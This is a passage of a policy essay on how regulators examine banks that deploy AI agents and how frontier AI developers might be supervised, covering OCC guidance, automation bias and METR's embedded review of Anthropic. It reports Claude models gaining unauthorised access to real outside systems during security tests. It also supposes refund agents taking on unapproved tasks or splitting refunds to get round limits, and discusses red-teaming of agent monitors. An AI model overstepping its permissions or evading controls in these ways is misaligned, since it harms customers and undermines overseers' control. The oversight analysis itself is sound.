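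The official wording supports both explanations, since "novel" suggests a poor fit and "rapidly evolving" suggests speed. If speed is the problem, the agencies can wait for a calmer period or revise the guidance every year, but neither will help if the method doesn't fit.

If the developer froze the agent's model for five years, the bank could spread the cost of testing over a long period, and its monitoring would track one stable system. The speed at which models change therefore seems to explain part of the difficulty. But customers would still ask for things that nobody had listed, and the agent would still refuse some refunds for reasons that nobody could establish. For a broad agent, the poor fit looks like a deeper problem than speed. Speed is also a weak reason for leaving agents out of a document as general as SR 26-2, because its advice to start from a clear purpose, test before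 use and let independent experts object would not go out of date with the next model. The UK and Canada have kept AI within similarly general principles.

Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general pressed Congress to close that gap by law.

### Validating each use

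A bank might avoid most of these difficulties by validating each of its uses of the general-purpose model instead of the model itself. SR 11-7 had already moved in this direction by telling banks to validate their own use of vendor products. In a newsletter on the new guidance, Sultan Meghji advises banks to run their higher-risk AI through their existing programme and record where the programme works poorly, for instance because outputs vary or the vendor keeps updating the model. The bank would also record a compensating control for each problem. Certavixx Technologies proposes assessing the whole system that decides and acts, including its tools and permissions as well as the model.

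Model validation works well when an agent handles complaints about duplicate payments. The bank defines a duplicate as two payments of the same amount to the same payee within three days, and allows the agent to return one of them, up to $500. It then runs the agent on 3,000 past complaints whose correct answers are known from the ledger. The validators therefore have an intended use, known outcomes to compare with the agent's, and a sample that resembles the agent's work.

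Validators can check some claims without the trials. If the payment system itself rejects any unapproved refund above $500, they can read and test the few lines of code that enforce the limit, and the result holds whatever the model does. They still have to consider ways around the limit. An agent could split a $5,000 refund into ten refunds of $500, so the code should also cap the daily total for each customer.

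The approach becomes harder to apply when customers bring other requests. The bank then needs a gate that sends messages about duplicate payments to the agent and everything else to a person. If customers send 10,000 messages a day, 2% of them concern something else, and the gate wrongly lets through 5% of those, the agent handles ten requests a day that nobody validated it for. The gate has to interpret free text, so it is probably a language model too and needs its own validation.

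The number of trials also grows with the number of uses. A bank with 40 validated uses and 3,000 trials for each must run 120,000 trials, and repeat them whenever the model changes. If a new version comes out every two months, that is 720,000 trials a year. A computer can do this cheaply when the answers can be checked against a ledger, but it is impractical when people must judge the quality of advice. The bank can run fewer trials by keeping an old version for longer, if the developer still offers it. All 40 approvals also depend on one model, so a fault in it could affect every use at once. Validators therefore need to examine the inventory as a whole as well as each entry. This risk would be larger if many banks relied on the same model.

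A bank that narrows the uses of a general-purpose agent gives up some of the generality it wanted. An agent confined to 40 approved tasks is closer to 40 ordinary programs that customers can talk to. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for refunds and changes of address. But open-ended work, such as investigating an unfamiliar fraud or repairing old software, may have no narrow use to validate. The bank then has to rely on restricting what the agent can access and having people review its work before it takes effect.

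The developer can't adopt the same solution, because its model will be used in many places besides the bank's refund desk. It can instead test for particular failures, such as revealing one customer's records to another, in many simulated settings. Banks could use the results as the evidence that vendors were expected to provide under SR 11-7. They would still have to repeat the relevant tests with their own instructions, tools and customers' requests, because a failure rate measured on the developer's mix of tasks may not hold for theirs.

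## Examining a bank that uses AI agents

Government examiners judge whether a bank is in control of what it does. This includes whether the bank's own validators, who judge individual systems, did their job.

### The steps of an examination

US law requires a full examination of each bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. At the largest banks, examiners work all year. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018) is the handbook for examiners of national banks.

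The examiner in charge first scopes the examination by reading the previous report, the bank's financial returns and its customers' complaints, then deciding where to spend limited staff time. If complaints about refunds have doubled since the bank introduced its customer-service agent, the examination will cover the refund desk. Some weeks before the visit, the examiners send the bank a request letter for documents, which here would include the agent's instructions and permissions, the validation report, and the minutes of the committee that approved the project.

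Examiners interview staff to find out whether they work the way the documents describe. The manager who set the $500 refund limit can explain why it isn't $200, and the examiner can compare that explanation with the meeting minutes and a colleague's account. Questioning the agent would be much less useful, since its account of its own decisions may be wrong.

In transaction testing, the examiner picks individual cases and traces each from start to finish. For a refund, this means reading the customer's message, finding both payments in the ledger, confirming that the customer owed only one, and checking which account received the money. If 60 randomly chosen refunds are all correct, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of refunds are wrong. The bank's 3,000 trials would support a much stronger claim, but the sampled refunds are real work, so there was no test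 for the agent to recognise.

Some of this testing is easier with agents than it was with clerks. If the bank keeps good logs, they record every account the agent opened and every payment it made. The examiner can also ask the bank to rerun a refused complaint in a copy of the system with one fact changed, which was impossible with a clerk.

The examiners discuss their findings with managers and report them to the board. The OCC calls the serious ones matters requiring attention. Each describes a deficient practice, and the bank has to commit to correcting it by a certain date. Examiners later check that the bank made the correction and that it works. If not, they can lower the bank's rating or seek a formal order. Follow-up is harder with an agent, because the developer may have replaced the model since the bank made the correction.

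### What examiners asked in 2026

US financial regulators were examining AI before they had a document about agents. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that they oversaw AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and risk-based examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A few had also run examinations that dealt only with AI.

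By June 2026, examiners were routinely asking banks about AI. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters story whose only sources were three unnamed people who knew about the discussions, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas: lending, customer identity checks, and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked whether banks had a "kill switch" to shut a system down, who could use it, and how banks made sure that vendors and their subcontractors met the banks' own standards. One source said examiners had asked about exit plans. The examiners were gathering information and had not yet begun telling banks what to do. The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and the OCC did not respond.

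According to The Daily Record, a central worry was that a system might reach or infer data beyond what the bank had authorised. Inference is harder to prevent, because an access list controls which records the agent reads but not what it concludes from them. For example, the bank's agent has to read transactions to find duplicate payments. If a customer pays an oncology clinic every month, the agent can work out that the customer probably has cancer without opening any record it is barred from reading.

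Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group released a playbook in September 2026 with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The playbook covers generative AI, which the federal guidance on model risk leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though most of the very largest are national banks under the OCC.

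PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) warns that state examiners could ask even a bank that denies using AI to list its software, its suppliers and the tools that staff may use, and to show recent changes to its platforms. An update to a purchased product can add AI without anyone at the bank noticing, and employees sometimes use unapproved chatbots. These requests suit agents well because the examiner doesn't have to rely on the bank's idea of what counts as AI, and can compare two lists that different people compiled for different purposes.

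### The OCC's framework

The OCC issued a framework for its own examiners on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order issued that autumn, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean what US law calls artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary chatbots. According to a footnote, the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

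The framework groups sixteen components under six headings that the OCC calls pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each. The questions in the last column below apply each pillar to the bank's agent.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which actions may it take, and which may it not? |
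| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if it refunds the wrong people? |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What stops a refund of $5,000? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who watches it, and who answers for it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | If it goes down, how do customers get refunds? |
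| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | How does the bank know that the limit still works? |

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the components in more detail. Under performance monitoring, for example, a bank may track average performance as well as rare events that could cause material harm. The refund agent could succeed 99.9% of the time and still make one script error that corrupts every customer's statement. Under cybersecurity, a bank may treat the agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit, because a criminal who persuades the agent to send money doesn't need to break into the payment system.

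As part of its governance, a bank may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. An opinion piece in American Banker about SR 26-2 asked bankers whether they could name, without first making a phone call, the one person accountable for each agent now running in a critical process. An examiner could ask this at any bank in five minutes, and the bank would find it hard to prepare a misleading answer.

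These descriptions use "may" because the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should adjust their work to the importance of each AI use and the size of the bank. They should not treat AI as a separate risk category alongside credit risk or operational risk. For example, if the agent pays the wrong people, the examiner records an operational failure, just as if a clerk had made the mistake.

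### Which tier the agent falls into

The OCC tells examiners that a bank may classify a use of AI by the consequences of failure, how much the bank lets the system decide and do, and the degree of human oversight. The class does not depend on technical sophistication, so the simple payment agent in the OCC's example may rank above an advanced drafting tool.

Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, how well anyone can explain the output, and which other systems depend on it. The OCC also offers an illustrative method for using such factors to assign risk tiers, but a bank may use other tiers or none. Suppose the example bank sets up three tiers of its own and compares its agent with a drafting assistant.

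| | Drafting assistant | Agent with $500 limit | Agent with $50,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest single refund error | None | $500 | $50,000 |
| Can the bank reverse it? | Yes, by deleting the draft | Usually, from the customer's account | Less often, if the customer has moved the money |
| Human oversight | An employee edits every draft | Staff watch the daily totals | Staff watch the daily totals |
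| Tier | Low | Medium | High |

All three could run on the same model, so classifying them by sophistication would put them in the same category. The bank would then place either too many controls on the drafting assistant or too few on the $50,000 agent.

But the middle column leaves out the code editor, which the agent uses to repair the scripts that produce statements. A bad repair could affect every customer at once, so access to the editor probably belongs in the high tier whatever the refund limit. The bank can put the whole agent in the high tier, or it can remove the editor and give script repairs to a separate agent whose changes an engineer must approve. An examiner should be wary of a classification that averages the risk of an agent's permissions, because the average can be low even when one permission is dangerous.

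Counting human oversight as a factor also lets a bank move an agent to a lower tier by adding an employee to approve its actions. The agent would get the lower tier even if that employee approved everything, which would not reduce the risk.

### A task outside the permitted use

Permitted use is the bank's written statement of what an agent is for. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may also record what the agent is not designed to do, who may start it, which data and systems it may access, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The bank may write all this before deploying the agent and revise it after a material change.

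Suppose the bank's statement of permitted use covers refunds, changes of address and script repairs, and the agent agrees to sort a customer's transactions by tax treatment. That task is outside the agent's permitted use, and no validator has tested it.

Nothing has triggered a new risk assessment. The bank has changed neither the model nor its permissions, and a single customer request would not ordinarily count as a material change. With conventional software, somebody nearly always has to build something to support a new use, and the bank can require a review at that point. But a general-purpose agent can take on a new use when a customer types a sentence. A bank that reassesses its agents only after changes to the system will miss this kind of drift in how they are used.

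An examiner would probably miss it as well if transaction testing used a random sample. If one request in 1,000 falls outside the permitted use, a random sample of 60 has a 94% chance of containing none (0.999 to the power of 60). At 10,000 requests a day, that is ten unapproved jobs daily. A targeted search works better. The examiner can ask for every case in which the agent opened the code editor without a fault report on file, or in which it read more than a year of transactions to settle a complaint about one payment. This search finds only the kinds of unapproved use that somebody thought to look for, but it takes little effort and covers every case in the log.

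The examiner's conclusion should depend on how the bank handled the request. If the agent declined and passed the customer to an employee, the boundary worked. If the agent did the work but an alert reached a supervisor the same day, the boundary failed but the monitoring worked. If nobody at the bank knew until the examiner found the log entry, the bank was not enforcing its permitted-use statement. The examiner would then ask which boundaries the bank enforces in software. Telling the agent to avoid tax questions works only if the model follows that instruction every time, while removing the code editor from customer conversations doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

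### Whether a person can approve what an agent does

Human approval is the first control banks turn to, and it was prominent in the questions examiners asked in 2026. The OCC distinguishes two forms, which Morrison Foerster explains. A human in the loop reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

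Requiring approval before every action means the bank needs many reviewers or must limit the time spent on each review. Suppose 2,000 of the agent's 10,000 daily requests end in a proposed refund. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can get through about 210 in a seven-hour day, so the bank needs ten reviewers. At 20 seconds each, it needs only two. That is enough time to see whether the ledger shows two equal payments to the same payee, but not to check whether a repaired script will still work at the end of the quarter.

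Experiments on attention suggest that even the quick check will be unreliable, because errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling airport baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing refunds is a different task, so the figures may not carry over. If they did, and 1% of the 2,000 proposed refunds were wrong, reviewers would miss six of the 20 errors each day. A more accurate agent also gives its reviewers less practice at finding mistakes, so they may catch a smaller share of them.

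People also rely on a machine's answer when they have one. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges showed every student the correct readings, and some students also had an automated aid that usually alerted them to important events. On events the aid missed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

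Expertise reduces the effect but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to about 20% among inexperienced ones. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. None of these studies concerned bank employees or present-day agents, but they reached similar conclusions across quite different tasks, so a bank that relies on approval should have to show that its own reviewers do better.

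The bank can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. It adds 100 wrong refunds to the queue over a month, blocks them from being paid, and counts how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 80, the true catch rate probably lies between about 70% and 87%. The approval rate alone can't replace this test, because reviewers who approve 99.5% of proposals may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. The bank should also show reviewers the ledger entries before the agent's explanation, since a persuasive explanation could lead them to approve a wrong refund.

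Watching from outside the process has a different weakness, because people take time to react. Suppose a fault makes the agent send a wrong $500 refund every two seconds, and an employee needs five minutes to notice and press the kill switch. By then the agent has sent 150 refunds, worth $75,000. If the payment system limits the agent to $20,000 an hour, the bank loses at most $20,000 in that hour. The cap works without anyone's judgement or attention, and an examiner can test it in a few minutes.

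Software limits should therefore be the main control at the refund desk, with people reviewing the larger or stranger cases at a pace that lets them read each one. A reviewer who sees 40 such cases a day can open the account, call the customer and disagree with the agent. The rule that selects cases for review needs testing too, because this arrangement depends on sorting them correctly.

### Harker's template

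Patrick Harker, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, accepts that recent federal guidance did not set rules for banks' use of AI. But he argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

The refund desk is good evidence for this argument. Long before banks used AI agents, examiners checked whether a clerk could issue a refund alone, whether someone else reconciled the accounts, and whether the bank acted on complaints. They can check the same things now. The OCC's approach is close to Harker's because its framework supplements existing practice and puts an agent's failures into existing risk categories. Under this approach, examiners also don't have to settle whether a system counts as AI, because a payment to the wrong person is a problem either way.

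The old template fits less well where it relied on how clerks behave. Unlike clerks, agents may take up tax work because a customer asks, or all make the same mistake at once. When a clerk's handling of 60 cases looked sound, an examiner could reasonably expect the next case to go the same way, because people who are competent at one task tend to be competent at similar ones. But an agent can handle one complaint well and an apparently identical one badly. Examiners therefore need to add the targeted log searches and planted errors to the template. They also need staff who can carry these out, in addition to legal access to the bank.

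The template also covers only the bank. An examiner can establish that the bank's agent refuses valid complaints and can press the bank to stop using it for complaints. But this examiner does not supervise the model's developer, which is the company to ask why the model refuses them.

### How much leverage examiners have

Suppose the examiner has found all three problems in the example: a code editor that the bank forgot to classify, unapproved tax work, and reviewers who approve everything. The OCC's framework doesn't require the bank to fix any of them. The examiner can instead rely on the general duty to operate safely and on specific laws, such as the federal rules requiring banks to investigate payment errors that customers report. Newsroom America notes that the OCC still expects banks to conduct every activity safely and lawfully, whatever technology they use. Banks also tend to prepare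 for the questions they expect, and Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework shows what examiners may consider.

Recent policies have made it harder for examiners to require a bank to fix a problem they find. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve matters requiring attention mainly for violations of banking law and practices that could reasonably be expected to materially harm a bank's financial condition. Examiners could offer suggestions about lesser concerns. The OCC had already removed reputation risk from its handbook in March 2025, so its examiners can no longer object to an agent because it will embarrass the bank. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that examiners will not criticise a community bank solely for how often it validates its models, if its approach suits its risks.

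Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the agencies to scrap the policies that raise the threshold for examiners to criticize a bank. She warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

In explaining the change in April 2026, the OCC cited reducing unnecessary burden and promoting risk-based examination. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* carries a later OCC statement that calls its approach "rooted in law" and the revised standards clearer and more consistent. SVB's history gives the agencies' case some support. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review found that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Those findings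 had not made the bank deal with the problem that mattered, and examiners limited to fewer findings might press harder on each.

Still, a threshold of harm to the bank's financial condition fits agents badly. If an agent wrongly refunds $2 million at a bank with $5 billion of capital, the loss is 0.04% of capital, too little to count as material. Much of the harm from a customer-service agent falls on customers in small amounts and may never show in the bank's accounts. The examiner can act if the agent breaks a consumer or privacy law. But if the examiner finds that reviewers approve everything, no law has been broken and no money lost yet. Under the proposed standard, the examiner might only be able to suggest that the bank look into it, even though fixing this problem is what would most likely prevent a later failure.

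Regulators have a practical reason to avoid detailed rules. People who spoke to Reuters said the technology was moving so much faster than rulemaking that formal guidance could soon be out of date, The Daily Record reports. That risk applies to guidance on how to test a particular kind of model, but much less to a requirement that a bank show an examiner it can halt any money-moving agent within, say, one minute. A bank could meet that requirement with this year's model or the next, and an examiner could cite a violation if the agent didn't stop in time.

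## Examining a company that builds AI agents

US bank agencies have some powers over firms that supply banks, but no general right to enter an AI developer's offices, read its files and question its engineers. Wills argues that governments should have this right over developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time.

### Why supervise developers

Wills starts from how quickly AI changes. Legislators who write a detailed rule have to describe the technology as it stands, but developers may be training or using models differently by the time the rule takes effect. A supervisor can ask new questions every month without a new law.

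Developers also know much more than officials do. A developer learns what a new model can do before the public does, and may use the model internally first. Wills wants supervisors to find out about such capabilities while they are still secret.

The remaining premise is that many of the worst risks are speculative. Strict rules might hold back useful products to prevent harms that would never have happened. But a government that waits for proof may lack both the staff and the legal powers to respond when the proof arrives.

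Wills concludes that governments should build knowledge now and keep the discretion to act on it later. A legislature would bar companies from training models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and could pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

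These premises support giving supervisors the power to gather information better than they support giving them discretion. If nobody knows how likely a harm is, the official who blocks a release doesn't know either, whereas a bank examiner who dislikes a loan book can point to earlier banks that failed with similar ones. One reply is that supervisors need some discretion to choose what to ask for, and another is that they can start with small, reversible steps, such as holding a release for two weeks while the developer repeats a doubtful test. These replies make a good case for discretion over requests and short delays, but a weaker one for discretion to revoke licences, because a mistake there would do far more damage.

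In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills adds that the objective of supervision must outweigh the dangers of giving officials discretion, and that supervision must be able to achieve it. One of those dangers is arbitrary treatment, which would be harder to prevent at an AI developer than at a bank. US bank examiners now work alongside detailed capital rules, which set how much risk society accepts. In the 1960s there were few such rules, and Tarullo explains that examiners in effect made this choice themselves, one banking practice at a time. An examiner at an AI developer would have to make the same kind of choice on nearly every question. Written reasons, a right of appeal and a published list of grounds for delaying a release would make decisions more consistent, but a legislature would still need to tell examiners how much risk is acceptable.

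### How often, by whom and from where

Placing inspectors at desks inside the company is only one feature of the closest kind of bank supervision, though it is the one people who propose intensive oversight often picture. A government could adopt the other features without it.

| Kind of examination | In banking | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | A full examination every 12 or 18 months | A yearly review, or one before each major release |
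| Continuous | Daily to quarterly reports, regular meetings and occasional deeper reviews | A steady flow of test results, incident reports and monitoring data |
| Dedicated | A team that works on one bank only | A team that works on one developer only |
| Resident | OCC staff based in a large bank's offices | Examiners based in the developer's offices |

UK supervisors monitor large banks closely but tend not to station people inside them, because they can do almost all of the work remotely. Supervisors could probably examine AI developers in the same way.

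The case for continuous examination is stronger than the case for resident examiners. A developer could train a model, use it internally for months and replace it between two yearly visits. Reviews tied to public releases would also miss that period. Internal use matters because a model that helps write the developer's code and run its experiments can affect the next model before anyone outside the company has seen either.

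Dedicated teams need many people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest US bank groups, or 120 to 160 in all. Teams of that size at five AI developers would require 75 to 100 examiners. A government could easily afford this, and could charge the developers for it, as bank supervisors commonly do. It would probably be harder to find 75 people who understand how developers train and test these models and would accept a government salary.

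Wills also warns that anyone who holds a developer's secrets becomes a target for hackers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has had access to several developers' systems, has already had two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR (2026), which disclosed both incidents, believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

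As a precaution, examiners should inspect the most valuable material, above all the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), on the developer's own machines and never take a copy away. This is the best reason for having examiners on the premises at least some of the time. They can also do without some secrets. For example, they seldom need the details of a training algorithm to judge whether a company acted on a bad test result.

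### What an examiner would look at

Suppose an examiner visits the developer after several banks report that their agents refuse valid refunds. The examiner first asks for the results of every safety test run, including those the company did not publish, with the date and model version of each. The examiner then reruns a sample. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Solaiman also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The examiner should therefore test an agent with tools like those the banks gave it.

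The rerun may show that the fault appears in every copy, or only in copies given certain instructions. Either finding would be new to the banks, since each sees only its own agent, but it would not explain why the model refuses.

A company's internal use of its models also leaves records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists several controls on such use: automated review of what the models did, restricted environments for running them, checks on code changes, and a review before staff may use a new model. For each control, an examiner could ask to see the alerts it raised and ask who read them and how soon.

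Logs are the largest body of evidence and the one where it is easiest to miss something. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them and found no other case as serious.

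Random sampling would almost certainly have missed all four incidents. If each took up one transcript, an examiner who drew a million of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of them. It would be more useful to examine how the company chose which transcripts to search, because the original set didn't include the fourth incident. An examiner could compare that set with a separate list of every test environment and its network settings. Outside scrutiny can also help before the outsider has read anything, as it did when METR's request led Anthropic to find its own omission. However, Claude did the second review, so it may have overlooked faults that Claude models share.

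Developers also hold their models' written reasoning, which examiners can search for signs of trouble, although it often omits what drove a decision. Examiners with access to a model's weights could have specialists study its internal workings, but for now this would be more useful for checking particular claims by the developer than for assessing the model as a whole.

### Examining management when nobody can measure safety

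Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a model's safety. Bank supervisors cannot observe a bank's chance of failure either, and the Federal Reserve usually assesses whether the bank has sound ways of finding and controlling its risks. Examiners look at the risks directly when a question is especially important or the bank's answers look doubtful.

An examiner can apply this approach to a developer fairly easily, because an outsider can check the answers to questions about management. For example, the examiner can ask whether the review of a new model finished before staff began to use it, who could have stopped its release, and whether that person has ever stopped one. If a test gave a bad result, the examiner can ask whether the company changed the model or the test.

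An outsider can also judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, even without an agreed measure of safety. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report on the automation of research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, question wording and framing, and noted that people are known to answer such surveys inaccurately.

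But sound management of a risk doesn't prove that the risk is low, and a well-run safety committee could distract an AI examiner just as SVB's procedures distracted its examiners from the bank's cash position. An examiner could therefore test whether the controls work. METR, playing the attacker, has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. An examiner could plant 100 harmful actions in an agent's activity and count how many the monitoring catches, much as a bank can plant wrong refunds. This would measure how well the monitoring works, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

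### METR at Anthropic

The closest working example of developer supervision is private and voluntary. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun this work. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

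EconoTimes reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it may require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, came from an earlier arrangement with less access. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They assessed how likely Anthropic's models were to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims the company did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the company's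 case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's November work was more in-depth. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also saw Anthropic's internal figures on training, computing power, test scores for unreleased models and its employees' use of AI. METR took no money for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

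METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

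Private access changed what METR could conclude. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was compatible with that number, but most readers would have inferred a smaller speedup. Bank examiners routinely look for this kind of gap between a firm's internal estimates and its public account.

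According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from the public a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up its competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow progress, and endorses a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

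Before this work appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic socially, receives free model use worth a great deal of money, has only about 35 employees, and can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. On this view, the comparison with bank supervisors is false.

The complaint about staffing is well supported. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about 28 person-weeks, which a Federal Reserve team of 15 would complete within two weeks. The complaint about independence is harder to assess. METR has published conclusions that embarrassed the company, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But nobody can know how a more distant evaluator would have written them.

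Like METR, bank examiners have evidence that the public can't see. Their reports are confidential and normally not published at all, but they can use the evidence to require changes at the bank. METR's only leverage is publication, so every redaction that Anthropic requires reduces METR's influence over the company. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, as Gyges points out, while a bank can't dismiss its examiner.

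### Officials with legal powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, legal powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, whether or not they are based there. The companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply.

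The AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to establish whether a company complies, or if the office needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR says on its website that it is one of the organisations giving the office technical help.

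These powers go well beyond what Anthropic has granted METR, but the office would use them mostly when it had a reason to open a case. The Act does not require a dedicated team at each developer. Its duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so the office's authority over a model that a developer uses only internally is less clear.

New York's RAISE Act puts the state's office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and after amendments it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish how they manage severe risks and report any safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The office will assess the developers and issue a yearly report. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and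 $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company of Anthropic's size.

| | OCC at a national bank | EU AI Office | New York's office | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | Law | Law, from January 2027 | The company's consent |
| Main source of information | Continuous examination | Documents, and evaluations when needed | Published plans and incident reports | Internal data and interviews |
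| Can someone order changes? | Yes | Yes | Mainly through the courts | No |
| Can the firm end it? | No | Not while it sells in the EU | Not while the law applies to it | Yes |

METR has the deepest access of the three bodies concerned with AI, but the least power. New York's arrangement relies on what companies report, although the state chose a department whose staff have experience examining firms. That experience includes the failure of Signature Bank, which the department helped supervise and closed two days after regulators closed SVB.

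### Whether supervision makes banks safer

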